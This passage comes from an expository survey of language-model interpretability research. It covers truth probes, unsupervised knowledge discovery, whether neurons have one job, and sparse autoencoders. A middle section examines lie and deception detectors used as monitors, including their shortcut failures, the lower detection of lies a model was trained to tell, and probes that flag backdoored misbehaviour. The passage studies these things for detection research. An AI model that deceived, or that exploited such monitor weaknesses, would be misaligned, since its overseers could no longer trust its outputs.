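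The test becomes uninformative when the deletion removes almost everything. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the researchers deleted 738 directions for grammatical role. Deleting the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, they deleted 820 directions, more than the space contains, and accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of deletion.

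Deleting one property also removes others that are correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned nearly to its original level or above it for five of the six properties. For grammatical role it reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other useful information too. Retraining can itself improve accuracy, so the five recoveries are somewhat weaker evidence that those deletions removed little else.

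Finding that a deletion does no harm is also limited evidence that the model doesn't use the deleted information. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at one layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest. When the target word was hidden, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random deletion did.

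### Searching for truth without labels

Truth probes raise a further problem, because people can only label statements whose truth they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself is no longer an obvious difference. It then trains a linear probe to assign probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two texts by minimising

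$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth are likely to satisfy these conditions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true",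 so the researchers used whichever side gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the conditions do not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, $h$, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Then

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0,$$

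because $h$ is either 0 or 1. Every such feature achieves the lowest possible loss.

The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every feature, or that training would find the right probe. Cover's count partly addresses this. In 4,096 dimensions, 600 questions in a single wording give only 1,200 points, so a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers to the training questions. Probes fitted to most of those sets would fail on new questions, unlike a probe fitted to a real feature of the text.

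Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews in prompts for Chinchilla 70B. Many CCS probes learned to detect the word perfectly, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and stated her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

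With ordinary prompts, CCS still worked well, so truth or sentiment was often the most prominent feature. But simpler methods that only look for the largest difference between paired activations worked about as well, which suggests that the consistency conditions contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features before the search. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that prominent features unrelated to truth still misled every probing and prompting method it tested, and combining several predictors only partly helped.

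### Truth and deception probes on new data

Probes trained on labelled data can also learn shortcuts present in the dataset. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain factual statements, but their AUC was about 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" added. A probe that detected whether two things go together, such as a city and its country, would behave this way. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

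Ying and colleagues tested transfer more widely. Their probes had an AUC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on, and probes for definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics mostly worked on one another's data. But they failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so one direction can cover the kinds of lie in the training data. The researchers warn that it may still miss new kinds.

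In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary chat, though they called this performance insufficient as a robust defence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

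von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the shortcuts directly. They had models answer questions both as a normal assistant and in a role such as flat-earther or medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says, whatever the role. At first each answer appeared with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. In a separate test, only the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction. For instance, the model had to answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which was correct, and "[11]".

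| What the probe learned from | AUC, original prompts | AUC, same role-play prompt | AUC, wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
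| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. The first four probes come from earlier work, and in the last column they mostly ranked the obedient answer as the truthful one. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe to ignore obedience, so its perfect score in that column is unsurprising. Its score under the shared role-play prompt is better evidence, although they expect it to have other weaknesses. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known shortcuts but scored only 0.171 under the role-play prompt, so some shortcut remains unidentified.

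Lies a model is trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed what they were concealing. They tested two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. Median accuracy, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, was 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. They also found little evidence that models in earlier studies believed the opposite of what they had learned to say, so some poor results for lie detectors may reflect answers wrongly labelled as lies.

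It is unclear how much it helps to train on more varied data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which training on many datasets improved transfer to other datasets. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports no such benefit from fine-tuning whole models as detectors instead of training probes. The detectors' AUC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on and 0.70–0.75 on the rest, and mixing in more datasets didn't close the gap. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them, so the labels were uncertain.

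### Using a probe without knowing why it works

A probe used as a monitor only has to predict well on the inputs where people use it, and some probes have done so with very little training data. Anthropic built probes from generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. These probes predicted misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99 in models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, although the probes' training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that probes can effectively detect lies with little compute in Chinese models that censor some topics.

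A probe that works in one setting may not work in another. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a similar probe, built from a single yes-or-no question, and it had an AUC of 0.549 on the role-play answers.

How reliable a probe must be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other tools, from a "strong hope", that the detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that detects general misbehaviour instead of lying could satisfy the weak hope. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

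How useful a deception probe is depends on how often the model lies. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2% of them while flagging 1% of honest responses. It will flag about 7 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones. That may be a useful shortlist for a human reviewer, but it would be a poor basis for shutting a model down.

A direction that works for detection may also be the wrong one for changing the model's behavior. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along several truth directions while the model compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's average preference for the right answer, by 0.05 in log-probability. The direction that detected every kind of lie reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that this direction may be a blend of the specific ones, and that only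 the specific ones affect the model's output.

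## Neurons as units of analysis, and the labels given to them

Ying and colleagues suspected that their general truth direction was a combination of more specific ones. A researcher cannot tell from activations alone which directions are combinations and which are components. If two numbers in an activation are 3 and 1, the same activation has coordinates 2.83 and 1.41 along the diagonals $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Each pair of numbers determines the other, so switching between them loses no information. A set of directions used this way is called a basis, and there are infinitely many.

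### What a nonlinearity changes

Researchers can rotate the residual stream freely, but not the neurons of an MLP block, because the block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately. ReLU, for example, turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Researchers call the neurons a privileged basis, meaning one that the network's computation singles out.

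If two concepts share a ReLU neuron and one of them pushes its input far below zero, the neuron outputs 0 and the other concept's signal is lost. This creates pressure during training to keep unrelated concepts in separate neurons, but other factors, such as a shortage of neurons, may outweigh it.

Where researchers measure activations within the block also matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations just after the nonlinearity and found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the block's output, after the output matrix had mixed the neurons together.

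### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes one in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept. Barez and colleagues require only that people can recognise a concept as the same information in different contexts, and they allow for concepts that only the machine uses. A neuron that looks polysemantic to a person could therefore be responding to one concept that has no human name.

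The best-known explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, two neurons can store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is $-0.5$, so if only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and a ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$, so each feature appears at half its strength. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a very small network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

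Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways this can happen. In the simplest, two features lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron space. The features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both. The network could also encode features nonlinearly, or represent things by composition without having separate features. A rotation is enough to separate the features on the diagonals, but separating features in superposition requires more directions than there are neurons, which sparse autoencoders are meant to supply.

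### One neuron, four datasets

The usual way to label a neuron is to run many texts through the model, list those that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can mislead badly, using 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia text, and novels.

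Among the Quora questions, the top-activating examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top examples began with dates. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a convincing label and no reason to doubt it.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. But both found one in 27 of the 33 top-ten lists for randomly chosen directions. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

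Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. The activations for the four datasets lie in largely separate regions, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another. The researchers also blame annotators' tendency to see patterns that aren't there. Some trends were real but confined to one dataset. Within a given dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

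Critics of neuron-level analysis often cite this study, but its "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer activation, not hidden units of an MLP block. No nonlinear function acts on those coordinates one by one, so it is not surprising that random directions did just as well. The warning about top examples doesn't depend on this choice of units, since any list of top examples reflects the dataset it came from.

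Using varied text helps avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied MLP neurons that promote a particular next token, and checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text.

### Labels written by a language model

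GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, far too many to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label them all at OpenAI:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. A model that has only the description guesses the neuron's activations on each token of some text.
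3. The description's score measures how closely the guesses follow the real activations.

By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable. But a neuron can score low because it is hard to describe, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because the second model guessed badly from a good description. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, and reported that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

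The labels also did poorly on stricter tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. The label "years" fails if the neuron doesn't activate on "1997" or does activate on "42 apples". The paper also tests whether the neuron causally carries the concept to the model's output. Even for the labels that GPT-4's scoring rated highest, error rates were high and the neurons had little or no causal effect. The error rates are stronger evidence against the labels, because a neuron with an accurate label can still have little effect alone if other neurons carry the same information or compensate for its loss.

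### The case that most neurons have one job

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has concluded that the field gave up on neurons too early. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, begins with InceptionV1, the image model that contained the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

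Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, which he and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered it from that combination. He now reports that no later neuron reads the combination.

In language models, he attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think its inputs were unrelated, but each step makes sense.

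His headline number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. The neurons of such models have a gate. A neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x),$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $g$ and $u$ are weight vectors, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to 0 for large negative $z$. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

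Counting poles makes the total look cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. The percentage also depends on the threshold below which the auditor ignores activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it might have one job with offshoots or three jobs, depending on the threshold. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the percentage as precise. Errors sometimes made neurons look less clean than they were. An automated tool gave the same neuron "unrelated jobs" because it looked only at earlier text and missed that the next word was "boat".

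The increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore doesn't measure progress on one scale, because the model, the tools and the criterion all changed. A description can fall below the 2023 threshold because it predicts activations poorly, even if the neuron has one main function.

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who replied to the essay before Goodfire published its technical paper, accepts that some neurons once thought polysemantic respond to only one thing. He also likes recursive generalization as an explanation for why a neuron might combine related concepts. But he doubts that the texts that activate a neuron most show everything it does, since they may give a plausible but incomplete account. He objects that many of the essay's experiments shrink a layer drastically, in some cases to ten neurons. Superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons, so he would not have expected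 to see it there.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small blocks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one further shared expert processes every token. The researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged.

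The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, for example, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6%. Replacing the deleted activations with zero also changed them relatively little, because they were the ones closest to zero.

A small number of strong activations would be little use if each neuron had many roles. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" with the same computational function. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

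AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing them from near misses, passages that resemble the description but don't activate the neuron, because random text contains few of those. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token corpus. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage.

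The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether the sparsity result holds in other models. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP block. For each model, the post reports how many neurons must be kept for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
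|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Accounting for one token takes a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the total number of neurons increases 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a researcher would have to read 286,000 labels to account for one token in the largest Gemma model. Some of those labels might be redundant, and a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may need far fewer. The result is a reason to object when large models are called easy to read, but it doesn't show that their neurons each have several functions.

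The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons the researcher counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all these neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers the share to 12% with the same rise in loss.

In mixture-of-experts models, routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so their strongest activations may fall on a few kinds of token because the router has sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting. The post doesn't report this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,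 where routing depends much less on what the token is.

Anthropic earlier built models with an activation function called SoLU, $x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$, in which strong activations suppress weak ones. SoLU made neurons easier to interpret but worsened the models' predictions until the researchers added an extra normalisation step. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a web post on that work, they came to believe that the step helped partly by letting superposition back in through the smaller activations. The low activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could contribute to the 2.9% in a similar way, though nobody has shown that they do.

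### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most labels describe what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron contributes to the output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted that vector with the J-lens, a method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates the average effect, over many texts, of a small change at one layer on the final layer, then lists the tokens that the change promotes.

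One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model's output toward "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and Cammarata's 90% support each other only loosely, because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of poles. The J-lens could also miss an output that matters to later neurons but doesn't correspond to a word, because it expresses everything in vocabulary tokens and relies on averages.

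The labels are useful even if incomplete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other recent work still finds that many neurons are shared. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) measured how much each neuron in a layer contributes to patterns for abstract ideas, which the paper calls archetypes, and to patterns for topics and languages. Few neurons contributed mainly to one of the three, and distinguishing an archetype from a topic mostly required looking at the set of active neurons rather than a single one. The paper attributes the sharing partly to some archetypes usually occurring with certain topics, so that shared neurons help the model predict one from the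 other. This is close to Cammarata's claim that neurons combine related things, but it also means that a single neuron's label leaves out much of what the layer represents. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context, but doesn't measure how often this happens in large models.

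### More facts than neurons

Heimersheim still believes in superposition mainly because language models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. He sees no way for them to do this if every neuron has only one meaning. He distinguishes storing many features in one vector from computing more functions than there are nonlinear units. A model could do the first without the second.

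Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes roughly that position. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. She argues that if features interfered everywhere, there would be too much noise, and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites the method described earlier that divides a model's weights into small parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. The method could have missed parts, which would make that count too low.

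A model doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact, because it could store facts in combinations of neurons. Twenty neurons form 1,140 different groups of three. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits with facts being stored in combinations of meaningful neurons. But combinations can share neurons, and nobody has counted how many facts a real model can store this way before the facts interfere with one another.

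No one outside Goodfire has tested Cammarata's 90% figure. Inneratom-ai plans a labelling study, but its result will depend partly on the texts it uses. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. In these cases, a person can't guess the model's behaviour just by reading the prompt, and a misleading label would do the most harm.

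Labels would still be a problem if researchers analysed other directions instead of neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third. A label such as "negative sentiment" would be right for such a direction at one strength and wrong at another. Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so they may put the model in states that ordinary text never produces. He also accepts that some directions may behave consistently. The result is still relevant to labels for a neuron's output, because a neuron adds the same vector at different strengths on different tokens.

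## Sparse autoencoders and other learned simplifications

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns more directions than a model's activations have dimensions, as superposition would require. Researchers train it on the activations, usually at one layer, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. Many researchers hoped that each direction would be one feature of the model.

### What the training objective leaves out

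For an activation $x$, an SAE computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $f$, most of them zero. Each entry is the activation of one "latent", and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with length one. The second step multiplies the directions by their activations and adds them up to get $\hat x$, the reconstruction. With ReLU as $\sigma$, the usual training loss is

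$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that few latents are active at once. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. The largest SAE trained for *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) had 98,304 latents for the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream, with about 44 active on an average token.

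An SAE's training loss doesn't depend on how the network later uses $x$. Suppose an activation's first number is always 10 or −10 and its second is 0.1 or −0.1. An SAE that reproduces the first and always outputs 0 for the second explains 99.99% of the variance. If the next layer uses only the second number, the reconstruction omits all the information that layer uses.

Researchers can check for this by replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ in the model and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report how much of the damage caused by ablating $x$ the reconstruction avoids, as a percentage, which again depends on the value ablation puts in place of $x$. Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE scored 91.5% relative to zeroing and 87.6% relative to mean ablation. A high percentage can still correspond to a large loss in performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*,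 estimated from scaling curves that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the compute, or even a hundredth.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents are the units the network computes with. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the other assumptions this conclusion requires: that the latents' directions are the model's own and not an arbitrary alternative, that they don't divide into simpler ones, that each stands for one concept, and that none are missing. Researchers can test several of these assumptions by training more than one SAE on the same model.

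### Bigger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two of them, they added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

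By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, or 43%, had no close match in the smallest. Lin and Liu summarise the results by saying that about a third of a larger SAE's features are absent from a smaller one. One of the new latents responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose 0.59 above its usual level, while the larger SAE's rose 0.29.

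A small dictionary has to leave some features out. Larger dictionaries have been found to combine features that smaller ones keep apart, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so only one is active. The second solution is sparser but contains no new information, and a researcher who saw only that dictionary might conclude that the network has no general representation of blue.

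To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions of one of their larger SAEs. The meta-SAE described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

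The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of those ideas. We also can't tell from the decomposition whether GPT-2 computes with "Einstein", with the parts or with both. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible if the autoencoder is a tool, but it means giving up on finding a single correct list of features.

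### Same data, different seed

The list of features an SAE finds can also change when its size stays fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched the latents in each pair to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match by encoder direction as by decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The shared fraction was 42% for an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents still appeared in only one run.

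Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. A researcher with only one of these SAEs would have no reason to suspect that the latent was peculiar to that run.

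How much this matters depends on what the unshared latents do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, much more than the 42% above, perhaps partly because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Deleting unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often.

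The unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in different runs but divided it up differently, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but the directions they learned within it changed from seed to seed, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The same mechanism may explain the instability in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for every unstable latent.

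Some designs are much more stable than others, at a price:

| SAE design (GPT-2, layer 7) | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With more training, the share of unstable latents in the TopK design fell but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. A better remedy was to pool the latents of several runs, keep those that reappeared most often and briefly train the resulting SAE. Its reconstruction quality was then nearly as good as usual.

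### A letter detector that skips "short"

A stable latent can still have a misleading label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied a simple property, the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. In an SAE that Google DeepMind trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

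The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular. On "short" the activation is $s+t$. An SAE with one latent for each has two activations of 1, and pays a penalty of $2\lambda$. Now give the second latent the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ instead. With an activation of $\sqrt2$ it reproduces $s+t$ alone:

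$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{s+t}{\sqrt2} = s+t, \qquad \text{penalty } \sqrt2\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda.$$

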